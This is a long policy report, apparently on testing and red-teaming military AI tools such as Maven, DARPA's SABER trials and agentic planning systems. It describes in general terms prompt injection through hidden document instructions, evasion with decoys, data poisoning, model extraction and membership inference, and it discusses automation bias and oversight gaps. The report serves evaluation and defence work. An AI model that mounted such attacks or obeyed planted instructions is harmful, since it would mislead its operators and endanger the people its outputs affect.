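A critic of an AI tool needs to run the tool or see good records of its tests, whereas a critic of an intelligence assessment can work from the same reports as its author. A devil's advocate who suspects that the launcher tool mislabels lorries can estimate how often it does so by checking a sample of its boxes against the video. A commander would find that estimate harder to dismiss than a theory about Hamas's intentions. But the estimate goes out of date when engineers retrain the model, so the critic needs continuing access rather than a single briefing.

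A critic's sincerity matters less in this kind of testing. If a hidden instruction in a document makes a language model leak a secret, it doesn't matter whether the tester likes the model. But deciding whether to use the tool at all still requires judgement. A headquarters deciding whether its analysts can safely act on 59 boxes when 40 are wrong would benefit from someone who sincerely thinks they can't.

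AI can also compromise the critics' own evidence. Suppose an agency's analysts and its devil's advocates both read the same model's summaries of intercepted messages. If the model omits an important message, both groups will miss it, so the devil's advocates would need to read some of the original messages themselves.

The Israeli unit was already struggling with such changes before October 2023. According to INSS, Sternberg and his co-authors described algorithms as black boxes and warned that the unit was small compared with the intelligence organisation it reviewed. They thought its members were falling further behind in technical skill while colleagues increasingly trusted automation. Hiring machine-learning specialists would help with the skills gap, but they would need the same protection as any other critic.

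It is unconfirmed whether the Israeli unit, the Red Cell or the British challenge office has a formal remit to examine the AI tools its own organisation uses. Even if one does, its members might need permission from an official who promotes the tools, as red teams in US intelligence agencies do under Directive 505.

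## Where technical testers come from

A devil's advocate who can challenge a general's argument may not know how to make a language model leak a secret. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), by Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, points out that most people who can run expert evaluations or red-team exercises at scale work for AI companies. A government that wants its own testers can hire them, fund a research centre, pay a contractor, ask for volunteers or call on reserves. Its choice affects what the testers may see and how freely they can criticise the government.

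### Government staff

In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to hire technical AI staff faster by using their special hiring and pay powers, which let them depart from ordinary civil service rules. The memorandum does not specify testers, so an agency could comply by hiring only engineers who install new tools.

According to the Office of Personnel Management's release *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, the Pentagon's 2026 recruitment campaign, War Force, wants engineers who can deploy and integrate AI, and design, build and maintain software, while working inside military units. The release doesn't list testing among their duties. In it, Emil Michael ties the campaign to the January AI strategy, which counts test and evaluation among the "blockers". War Force is therefore recruiting engineers to help units use AI rather than to test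 it, although an engineer who sits beside the launcher tool's users might be the first to notice that it mistakenly marks grain lorries.

Through its War Force campaign, the Pentagon is seeking to hire hundreds of software engineers for two-year tours (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*). The campaign follows a fall of nearly 11 per cent in the department's workforce (Defense News, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). It is part of a wider government programme, US Tech Force, which plans to hire about 1,000 fellows a year for one or two years and favours people early in their careers (LawAI, *US Tech Force*). A 26-year-old fellow may find it hard to contradict a colonel, though she doesn't depend on the colonel for promotion.

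Waiting for a security clearance can use up much of a short term. Kane and Chaudhry write that a clearance takes most of a year, and that an engineer can't start meaningful work until it arrives. War Force applicants must be eligible for a secret or top-secret clearance but don't need to hold one when they apply. If a recruit on a two-year term waits nine months after starting, she has 15 months left for classified work. With the same wait, a Tech Force fellow on a one-year term would have three. The department could reduce this loss by vetting people before their terms begin.

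The delay also matters for the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. Companies update their leading models every few months, so a tester whose vetting starts the day a model comes out may not get access until the company has replaced it. An agency that wants to test new models promptly needs people who already hold clearances, and it must pay them between tests.

The Pentagon's AI office was losing experienced people in 2025. In May, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named several who had left, including the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, and quoted an official who called the office "clearly in crisis". The office would not disclose how many employees had accepted resignation offers. Another official said many of the changes were meant to match staff more closely to the office's functions.

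The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*, an official says this had little effect on the mission because the other directorates have their own technical staff. That may be true, but the official declined to explain where the directorate's people and money had gone. In December Douglas Matty, who had run the office for about eight months, left to work on missile defence (DefenseScoop, 2025). It is unconfirmed how many of those who left had tested AI systems.

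Matty's successor, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov. Amazon is one of the eight companies with agreements to supply classified networks, so Stanley's office deals with his former employer. Nothing suggests that he has favoured it, and someone who has worked for a supplier may be better at questioning a sales pitch. But the AI office needs technical people from industry, and many of them will also have worked for its suppliers.

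### Federally funded research centres

Research centres can offer specialists a longer career in classified testing than a two-year tour does. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute already do classified evaluation work, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Bill Streilein, the AI office's first chief technology officer, has returned to Lincoln Laboratory, so the government has not entirely lost his expertise. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is more directly connected to operational testing, because it supplied the Pentagon testing office with technical expertise and analysis.

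These centres have less reason than a vendor to want a product to pass, and their evaluators are paid to find out whether it works. They are therefore the closest to professional critics among the available testers. But a centre is less independent when it judges a tool it helped to design, as Britain's defence laboratory would be.

Dependence on a few government customers is a more general problem. Soon after Hegseth's order of May 2025, IDA received notice terminating all its tasks for the testing office. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* quotes a letter to staff from IDA's president, retired general Norton Schwartz: "we cannot sustain our current staffing levels". IDA confirmed that it would shrink but had not yet dismissed anyone. The testing office had cost roughly $377 million a year, but IDA's share of that is unconfirmed.

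Some of the support probably resumed, since access to the test data that IDA manages was lost only temporarily. The number of evaluators the institute lost is unconfirmed, and there is no sign that Hegseth was punishing IDA for its findings. Still, an evaluator there learned that a decision about her client's budget could end her job, however good her work was.

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing of military AI at universities and research centres. The 2026 defence act already requires the department to set up a National Security and Defense AI Institute at a university, but they describe its mandate as workforce development and basic research. It would therefore not provide a permanent team of evaluators unless Congress or the department added evaluation to its mandate.

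### Contractors that sell both tools and tests

In 2024 the Pentagon AI office hired Scale AI, a San Francisco company, for a year to work out how the department should test language models. These are harder to score than the launcher tool, which is either right or wrong about a lorry, because two summaries of the same report can use different words and both be good. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* (2024), the company planned to have defence staff help produce pairs of prompts and answers, and several layers of reviewers check that each answer was as good as one expected from a person in the military. Testers would keep these examples away from the models and later use them for scoring.

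Scale would then summarise each model's strengths and limits in a model card, a short document for prospective users. It also planned to automate as much of the testing as possible, so that officials could roughly gauge a new model's performance soon after it arrived. Eventually, deployed models would alert the AI office when people began using them for subjects outside the tests.

When it announced the work, Scale AI described itself as the leading testing partner for frontier AI companies. DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia among the company's partners. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia now have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so the department bought its testing methods from a business partner of companies whose products it might need to test. That overlap has advantages, because a firm that tests models for their makers knows a great deal about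 how they fail. Using military staff and hidden questions would make it harder for anyone to skew the results.

The conflict grew as Scale sold more to the department. In September 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $100 million, and in May 2026 the AI office raised the limit to $500 million. According to *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026), any part of the department can use the agreement to order products including Donovan, which turns large amounts of data into advice for military and intelligence staff, and a separate platform for adapting, testing and deploying language models on classified networks. These orders don't require a new competition, and the AI office pays part of the cost.

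A command could therefore buy Donovan from Scale and use Scale's platform to decide whether Donovan works. Scale would have a commercial interest in the score, however good the platform is. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by having someone else choose the questions and check the scoring. It is unconfirmed whether it does so, or what share of the money goes to testing. According to The Next Web's *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract* (2026), Scale's investors include Meta, which makes its own language models. There is no public evidence that Scale has biased a test.

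Using the benchmarks that come with a vendor's product takes even less effort. Kane and Chaudhry call the Pentagon's reliance on them "rent-a-bench". If two companies offer models to summarise intercepted messages, and each supplies an accurate score on a test it chose itself, the agency still can't tell which model would miss fewer important messages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the AI office move beyond vendor-led pilots and set up a shared repository of benchmarks.

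Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue in *The Business of Military AI* that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technologies from which they profit. Their report, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also questions whether the Pentagon always has the data it needs to check a proprietary system's performance. Where it lacks that data, hiring more government testers would help only if the department also negotiated better contracts.

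Congress is considering modest changes. The House armed services chairman's draft of the 2027 defence act would require the department's civilian buyers to stay proficient in digital and AI literacy, according to ARI, an advocacy group. That could help them notice when a vendor's benchmark has little to do with the job. In October 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). More reporting would give evaluators something to examine, but someone would still have to check the reports if contractors wrote them.

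### Volunteers and bounties

The Pentagon has also asked people outside the testing profession to look for faults. Its AI office runs a programme called Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming, and in January 2025 it announced the results of a pilot on military medicine. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health records systems. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university took part, according to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025).

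The office announced the exercise and invited interested staff of the military health system. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) explains that the volunteers made up realistic cases so that no real patient's records went into the models. They tested three well-known language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias and kept the volunteers anonymous, which would also have protected anyone who criticised a tool that a superior wanted.

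The volunteers recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four per person. A spokesperson said that some involved demographic bias but gave few other details. The total can't be turned into an error rate without the number of answers that the volunteers read. Eight hundred faults would mean that up to 40 per cent of the answers were bad if the volunteers read 2,000, but no more than 1 per cent if they read 80,000. Officials described the findings as potential faults, and the number that reviewers later confirmed is not public.

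The AI office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. It is unconfirmed whether the office finished either one, or whether the makers of the three models fixed anything. The department would not give DefenseScoop the models' names. Hiding them during the exercise was sensible, but a military hospital choosing a chatbot afterwards would want to know which model did worst.

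These volunteers were critics during the exercise. They knew the work, had instructions to probe the models, and might one day have to rely on the tools themselves, but they had no say in what the department bought.

The same programme had offered a bounty in 2024, paying people for the faults they found. Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, describes it as a search for unknown risks in language models that began with open-source chatbots. A bounty can attract people who would never apply for a government job, and the sponsor can pay only for useful findings. But it also rewards people for finding faults that are quick to demonstrate. A participant might earn more by collecting offensive replies than by spending a month identifying which facts a model tends to omit from long reports. The size of the prizes and the number of faults found are unconfirmed.

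An open contest can also find new testers. In autumn 2024 Humane Intelligence and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, let any adult living in the United States enter an online red-teaming exercise. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, invent bad travel plans or reveal the endings of films. The organisers chose from the 30 highest scorers to form the team for a later in-person exercise at a security conference.

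An intelligence agency could not run a contest like that on a classified tool, because it would have to vet hundreds of strangers and give each of them a need to know. Even the test questions could reveal what the agency was looking for. The volunteers would also have trouble judging the answers. A doctor can invent a believable patient and recognise bad advice, but a member of the public can't be expected to know what an important intercepted message looks like.

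The agency could ask the public to test an unclassified copy of the underlying model. That might reveal general weaknesses, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document, but not how the model behaves when connected to secret databases. The agency could instead recruit a crowd of its own analysts. The medical pilot did something close to this, since its volunteers already worked in the military health system. Similarly, 200 cleared imagery analysts could try to fool the launcher tool, but they would have to leave their normal work and would probably share some blind spots. Kennedy and colleagues favour public exercises partly because in-house teams can be too alike and tend to look for harms that developers have already listed.

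### Reserves of outside experts

NSPM-11 proposes an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of people from outside government who would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls them "top non-governmental experts". Crowell & Moring, a law firm, expects them to come from the private sector, though the memorandum's wording would also allow academics and non-profit staff. ARI reads the plan as an admission that the government can't permanently hire all the AI talent it would need in a crisis.

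The memorandum does not explain how members would join, whether they would be paid, or who would clear them. Clearances matter most because the reserve exists to respond quickly. If vetting begins only when an agency calls members up, the crisis may be over before they can see the system. The memorandum also has no rules for members whose employers sell AI to the government.

The Reserve's stated tasks don't include testing, and it appears in a part of the memorandum about building capacity for AI adoption. This suggests that its members are meant to help agencies adopt AI, although an agency could use some of them as testers. Elsewhere, the memorandum mentions joint red-team exercises as one possible feature of partnerships with willing AI companies. Those partnerships aim to protect the companies' technology from theft and attack, so the exercises would mainly test security.

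The Office of Personnel Management had until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts" to establish the Reserve, and a planning meeting could have met that requirement. Whether the office has done more is unconfirmed, and no list of members or call for applications is known.

The Army already has a small reserve unit of this sort, Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. It commissions senior technology executives as part-time officers who advise Army leaders and keep their civilian jobs. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists four members from 2025 and three more who joined in June 2026. The seven include the technology chiefs of Palantir, Meta and the internet company Cloudflare, and two former senior employees of OpenAI. The Army says it has cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than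 18 months to about six months, so leaders can avoid long delays when they want someone badly enough.

The first group advised on ammunition supply data, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and drone defence. The Army does not mention testing of AI tools. These officers may well criticise Army bureaucracy, and Toh and Ayoub cite Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as a critic of excessive regulation who wants the military to move faster. He would be a poor choice to audit Maven, because his company builds it. It is unconfirmed whether he has advised the Army on Maven, and the Army did not explain in its announcement when an officer must stay out of decisions that affect his employer.

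## How an intelligence tool is tested

Suppose the Army gives ten cleared testers the launcher-marking tool for a month. If they plan their attacks around a mission, their commander learns what an enemy could do to a strike and how much effort it would take, which he wouldn't learn from a list of odd mistakes. The testers also have to compare the tool with the analysts who do the job now, and find out how well those analysts work with the tool's boxes on their screens.

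### An adversarial exercise, step by step

Testers first write down the mission and the harm they fear. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) says the people responsible for a system should state what it must never do as well as what it should do. The launcher tool, for example, should find launchers in time for a strike. It must not mark a grain lorry as a launcher, overlook a launcher that is about to fire, or let an enemy learn which vehicles it recognises. Sinha and colleagues add that, before testing starts, a team should estimate how much each part of the system matters to the mission and how likely an enemy is to exploit it.

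Next, the testers decide how much access their imagined enemy has. He may only be able to paint, cover or move his own vehicles. He may have captured a drone carrying a copy of the model and can practise deceiving it. Or he may have bribed someone at the company that labels the training pictures. A trick that requires only paint is usually more urgent to fix than one that requires the company's files, so the testers have to report each finding with the access it required. If engineers built the tool on a model that anyone can download, the testers must assume that the enemy has a complete copy.

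The testers and the tool's owner then agree on rules of engagement. These specify which networks the team may touch, what data it may copy, who can halt the exercise, and whom to call if the team finds a fault that could hurt someone that day. When the system under test can use tools, the rules must restrict the system as well as the testers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes involving models' hacking abilities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) treats these failures as symptoms of a testing practice that is still largely ad hoc.

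Only then do the attacks begin. Apart from prompt injection, most belong to one of four broad classes:

- In evasion, the attacker changes what the sensor sees, for example with camouflage or a decoy.
- In data poisoning, he corrupts the material from which the model learns.
- In extraction, he questions a model until he can copy it or recover some of its training data.
- In membership inference, he works out whether a particular item was in the training data. If that item is a photograph of his own base, he learns that someone has been watching it.

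For every attempt, including failures, the testers record the model's version and settings, the input, the output and the time taken. They usually summarize the results as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate describes a single session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The testers should therefore repeat each attack to measure how often it works, since a decoy that fools the tool in 3 of 10 attempts is a serious weakness, while an enemy may not bother with one that works in 3 of 1,000.

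Testers have to use judgement to grade severity, weighing the harm, the effort an attack takes and the chance that an analyst would notice in time. Suppose that the tool draws a false box around a cheap decoy in 30 of 100 attempts, and that corrupted training data makes it ignore launchers in snow. The decoy wastes missiles, and almost anyone could build it. The corrupted data could leave launchers unmarked for a whole winter, but the attacker would need an insider. The programme manager should not set the grade alone, since a high one could make him miss his fielding date.

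For faults that engineers can't fully repair, Sinha and colleagues suggest recording each successful trick as one example of its class of attack, so that nobody assumes a fix for one decoy pattern will stop other decoys. They compare such faults with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that manufacturers can't fully remove. The industry blocks the known exploits and adds other safeguards around the weak part. For the launcher tool, a safeguard might be requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm a box before Maven proposes a strike.

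Finally, someone other than the repairing engineer attacks the tool again, using the old tricks and new variations on them. Majumdar and colleagues call for a check that a fix has not caused new problems, and consider red-teaming without such follow-up performative. In this case the testers would also rerun the ordinary accuracy test, because a model trained to reject decoys may start to reject real launchers too.

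### DARPA's trials on vehicles and drones

Researchers have published many attacks on AI, but usually with control of the input or full access to the model. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wants to know which would work in the field. It writes on its *SABER* programme page that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's call for bids, sets out the rules. Companies build attack tools, other research teams lend existing AI systems, and a government red team of laboratories, research centres and officials carries out the attacks. There are two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance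 or a strike. Each exercise has four week-long trials, in months one, three, six and nine. The first trial uses only existing techniques, to give a baseline.

The red team gets no passwords, no planted back doors and no copy of the model before it attacks. It does have some information, because DARPA said in answers to bidders' questions that the toolmakers would start to receive details of the vehicles at the programme's launch. The rules also limit the exercise to attacks on the AI. The red team may break into a vehicle's computer to steal the model or alter the model's inputs, but it may not seize the steering directly. Without that limit, the trials might show only that the vehicle has poor computer security. But a real enemy would take the steering if that were easier, so the vehicle also needs an ordinary cybersecurity test.

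The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), showed bidders a diagram with eight places where an enemy could interfere, from the landscape in front of the sensor to the database that holds the training pictures. According to DARPA's call, an attacker who reaches the retraining data could make a model do badly in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. A good score on the range would not rule out that attack, so testers would also need to inspect the data and its history.

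DARPA scores the red team with a single number, AI red team effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5, and T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, the denominator is 0.4 and the score is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to be 40 per cent above the baseline by month nine, which here means 3.5. The red team could reach that by roughly halving its time and cost, without slowing the vehicle any further. The score therefore measures the red team's progress, and a commander who wants to know how much an attack could slow the vehicle needs P on its own.

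SABER tests models that classify or detect things, not the language models that summarise reports and suggest plans. It will also not produce results for some time. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award in May 2026. Neither exercise is confirmed to have begun.

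### Agents that plan and remember

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In a paper for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, Richard and colleagues asked whether current test methods could fulfil such a promise.

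Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume that they can describe the range of things a system might do, that they know its inputs, and that its connections to other systems stay fixed. They assume that it behaves similarly when they run it again, that earlier evidence still holds, and that its objective doesn't shift. They also assume that they can predict how the whole system will behave from tests of its parts, and that a person can supervise the system. According to Richard and colleagues, AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

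An agent might read the night's reports, choose further sources to search, and draft a strike plan by morning. If this takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task without an error only 67 per cent of the time. Testers who mark each answer separately would record only the 98 per cent figure. The agent may also behave differently after a month in a headquarters, even if nobody has updated it, because it has notes that it did not have during the test. If it hands part of the work to a second agent, both may give sensible answers that combine into a bad plan.

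Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims if the methods for checking those claims mature. Testers might show that one version of a strike-planning agent, working in one district from a fixed list of sources, can't send an order without an officer's approval, and that its plans vary by no more than a stated amount from run to run. They couldn't show that the agent plans strikes safely in general. The evidence should expire under a stated condition, such as the addition of a new data source or a set number of weeks in service, after which someone must decide again whether to field the agent. A named person should be responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

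Armies have long experience of how human staff officers fail and can question one about his reasoning. This helps justify using them without an assurance case, even though they also remember things, choose their own sources and have bad days. The paper's evidence comes from a review of documents, supplemented by interviews with experts, and not from a trial of a working agent. The paper also does not cover how to test human supervision, on which the department's promise of oversight depends.

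### Comparing the tool with analysts

A tool that resists attack may still perform worse than the analysts it is meant to help. In a fair comparison, the analysts and the tool look at the same pictures, and the testers know from a separate source what each picture shows. The analysts don't see the tool's answers and have about as much time as they would on duty. The results would favor the analysts if they were rested experts with ten minutes per picture, and the tool if they were new recruits with ten seconds.

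In the best-known result of this kind, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent public test data and attribute both figures to evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters. This source makes the figures more credible, because the corps would have to work with the tool and was not selling it. It is unconfirmed how many pictures the corps used, what mix of objects and weather they showed, and how long the analysts had.

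"Correctly" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 objects in the pictures, or that 60 of every 100 labels it gave were right. These two measures can differ widely. In the lorry-filled district, the launcher tool finds 95 per cent of the launchers, but two-thirds of its boxes are wrong. With either meaning, a tool that scores 60 per cent can be useful for searching thousands of pictures nobody would otherwise open, but it would be dangerous if people treated its labels as settled.

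The figures are also more than two years old, and engineers may have improved Maven's models greatly since then. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed, widened or reversed.

A newer comparison favours the machines, but on a different task, drafting battle plans. In DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment held in Las Vegas as part of a 2025 series, six industry teams and one military team worked on planning software with American, Canadian and British operators. According to *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, the best machine plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid" and took less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

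The comparison is lopsided because the 97 per cent is for the best machine and the 48 per cent is for people in general. These are also initial results, presented by the officer in charge of developing the capability. It is unconfirmed who judged the plans or how many there were. The speed advantage is probably real, and there is no reason why software should not beat tired officers at coordinating fuel, routes and timing. But the results do not show whether Maven can recognise a launcher.

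A score for recognising objects also does not apply to the language models now used in Maven. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a public benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task. That range is too wide to help a headquarters choose a model, and the questions were not military. An agency would have to test the exact version it plans to use on its own reports, as the planned Mystic Depot benchmarks would allow.

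### How many tests are enough

Suppose the launcher tool gets 60 of 100 pictures right. Another 100 pictures would give a slightly different score by luck alone. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of pictures. Here it is 9.6 points, so the tool's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. That is precise enough for some purposes, such as detecting a large difference. If the 18th Airborne Corps had tested Maven and its own analysts on only 100 pictures each, a 24-point gap between their scores would still have been very unlikely to arise by chance.

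Small improvements are much harder to detect. Say that a vendor delivers a new version and claims that its score has risen from 60 to 65 per cent. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. The number of pictures they need for each version is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05²

which is about 1,470. They can save a good deal by showing both versions the same pictures, because only the pictures on which the versions disagree then carry information about which is better.

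An agent that passes every test run may still fail occasionally, but testers can put an upper limit on how often. If an agent fails in 1 per cent of its runs, its chance of completing 300 runs without failing is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

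| What the tester wants to know | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| A score near 60 per cent, to within 10 points | About 100 pictures |
| The same score, to within 3 points | About 1,025 pictures |
| Whether a new version has gone from 60 to 65 per cent, using separate pictures | About 1,470 per version |
| The same, using shared pictures, if the versions disagree on 15 per cent of them | About 470 |
| That the failure rate is below 1 per cent | 300 runs with no failure |
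| That the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 runs with no failure |

These numbers are valid only if each test is independent and resembles real use. A thousand frames from one drone flight are closer to one test than to a thousand, because they show the same few vehicles in the same light. The numbers also don't apply when someone deliberately chooses cases that make the agent fail. An enemy who finds the one situation in a hundred where it fails will try to create that situation every time, so a low failure rate in ordinary runs can't replace a red team.

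If the model changes every month, the testers have to repeat the tests for each version. If two analysts each need five minutes to establish what a picture shows, 1,470 pictures take 245 hours of their time. The testers could reuse the pictures, but each reuse makes it more likely that the vendor learns the answers or tunes the model to them. With new pictures every month, they would need 17,640 a year. If each run of the agent takes two hours and the testers have one copy of the system, 300 runs take 25 days, and the next version arrives within a week.

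Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If twelve monthly versions are all exactly as good as the original, and testers compare each one with it at the 5 per cent significance level, using fresh pictures each time, they have about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one change that isn't there. They can set a stricter threshold, but then they need more pictures.

Skipping the retest is not safe. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that retraining a model in the field requires regression testing, which means rerunning earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse. A sensible compromise is to rerun a few hundred shared pictures and all the known attacks automatically on each version, and to save the expensive trials with fresh material and real users for large changes. This would miss small losses in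 performance, and the commander should know roughly how large a loss could go undetected. With 100 pictures, a five-point fall would usually be missed.

### Testing the analyst and the tool together

Testers cannot work out how often the tool and the analyst will both be wrong from their separate scores alone, because the two may make mistakes on the same objects. If Maven is wrong about 40 per cent of objects and an analyst about 16 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only 6.4 per cent. But a blurred or snow-covered vehicle is hard for both. If analysts make all their mistakes on objects that Maven also gets wrong, the figure is 16 per cent, and Maven's labels correct none of their mistakes. The figure could be even higher if a confident-looking yellow box leads an analyst to accept a wrong label that she would otherwise have rejected.

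Testers can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output even when it is wrong, by giving one group of analysts plain video and another the same video with the tool's boxes, some of which the testers know to be wrong. If 10 per cent of the first group mistake a particular lorry for a launcher, and 35 per cent of the second group do so when the tool has boxed it, the box has raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. The testers should also count the correct boxes that analysts reject, because analysts who have stopped trusting a tool lose its benefits.

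The effect of time pressure on analysts needs a separate trial. In the lorry-filled district, the tool draws 59 boxes, 19 right and 40 wrong. Suppose that analysts with two minutes per box keep all the right ones and reject 36 of the wrong ones. They pass on 23 targets, of which 4 are lorries. If analysts with 20 seconds per box also keep all the right ones but reject only 20 of the wrong ones, they pass on 39 targets, more than half of which are lorries. The tool's output is the same in both cases, so a test of the software alone would not reveal the difference.

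The Patriot air defence missile is the standard American cautionary example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, which had conditioned their crews to trust the system. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the crews had no way to question the sensor data when the system's assumptions no longer held. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, because more sceptical crews would still have been unable to check the data. A test of human and machine together should establish whether the screen gives a doubtful operator any means of checking.

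Israel's Lavender system raised the same worry on a larger scale. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told journalists they estimated its error rate at about 10 per cent, but this was not a published test result. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes aspects of that reporting. If the figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one reviewer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. These figures don't show how many of the mistakes the reviewers caught, which a test of the team would have measured.

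American targeting may be moving towards a similar pace. Intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. US targeting doctrine expects a positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, discussed the problem in May 2026 on GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast*. The programme's summary describes operators clicking through AI recommendations with little ability to question them. This is a journalist's account, but the Army could measure how often operators catch errors by planting known ones in an exercise run at 1,000 decisions an hour.

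An exercise to test an intelligence tool should include the databases and older intelligence used in the decisions it supports. During the war with Iran, a US strike on a school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far suggests that the cause was outdated intelligence and disconnected databases in the targeting system rather than a distinct AI error. Even if an image model had labelled the building's roof, walls and vehicles perfectly, the analyst might still not have known it was a school.

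## What secrecy prevents an evaluator from seeing

To find out why a school was on a list of military targets, an evaluator would need the intelligence databases, the targeting software and a record of how people used it. This material belongs to different organisations, and most of it is secret. Some of the secrecy protects sources and operations, and some comes from commercial contracts. Some records may never have existed.

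### Rooms, compartments and test data

An evaluator of the launcher tool first needs a clearance, a secure room to work in, and approved computers. Clearances take most of a year, and the Pentagon testing office has lost secure rooms. Kane and Chaudhry write that accrediting the Pentagon's own computing facilities takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems.

The evaluator may still not learn what the tool is for. If she tests it on ordinary roads while a compartmented operation uses it to watch one mountain pass, her score may not apply to the pass. It is unconfirmed whether a compartment has ever blocked a test of Maven, but the Pentagon acknowledges a wider problem. In an October 2026 memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that incorrect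 classification was "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning systems that don't share their contents.

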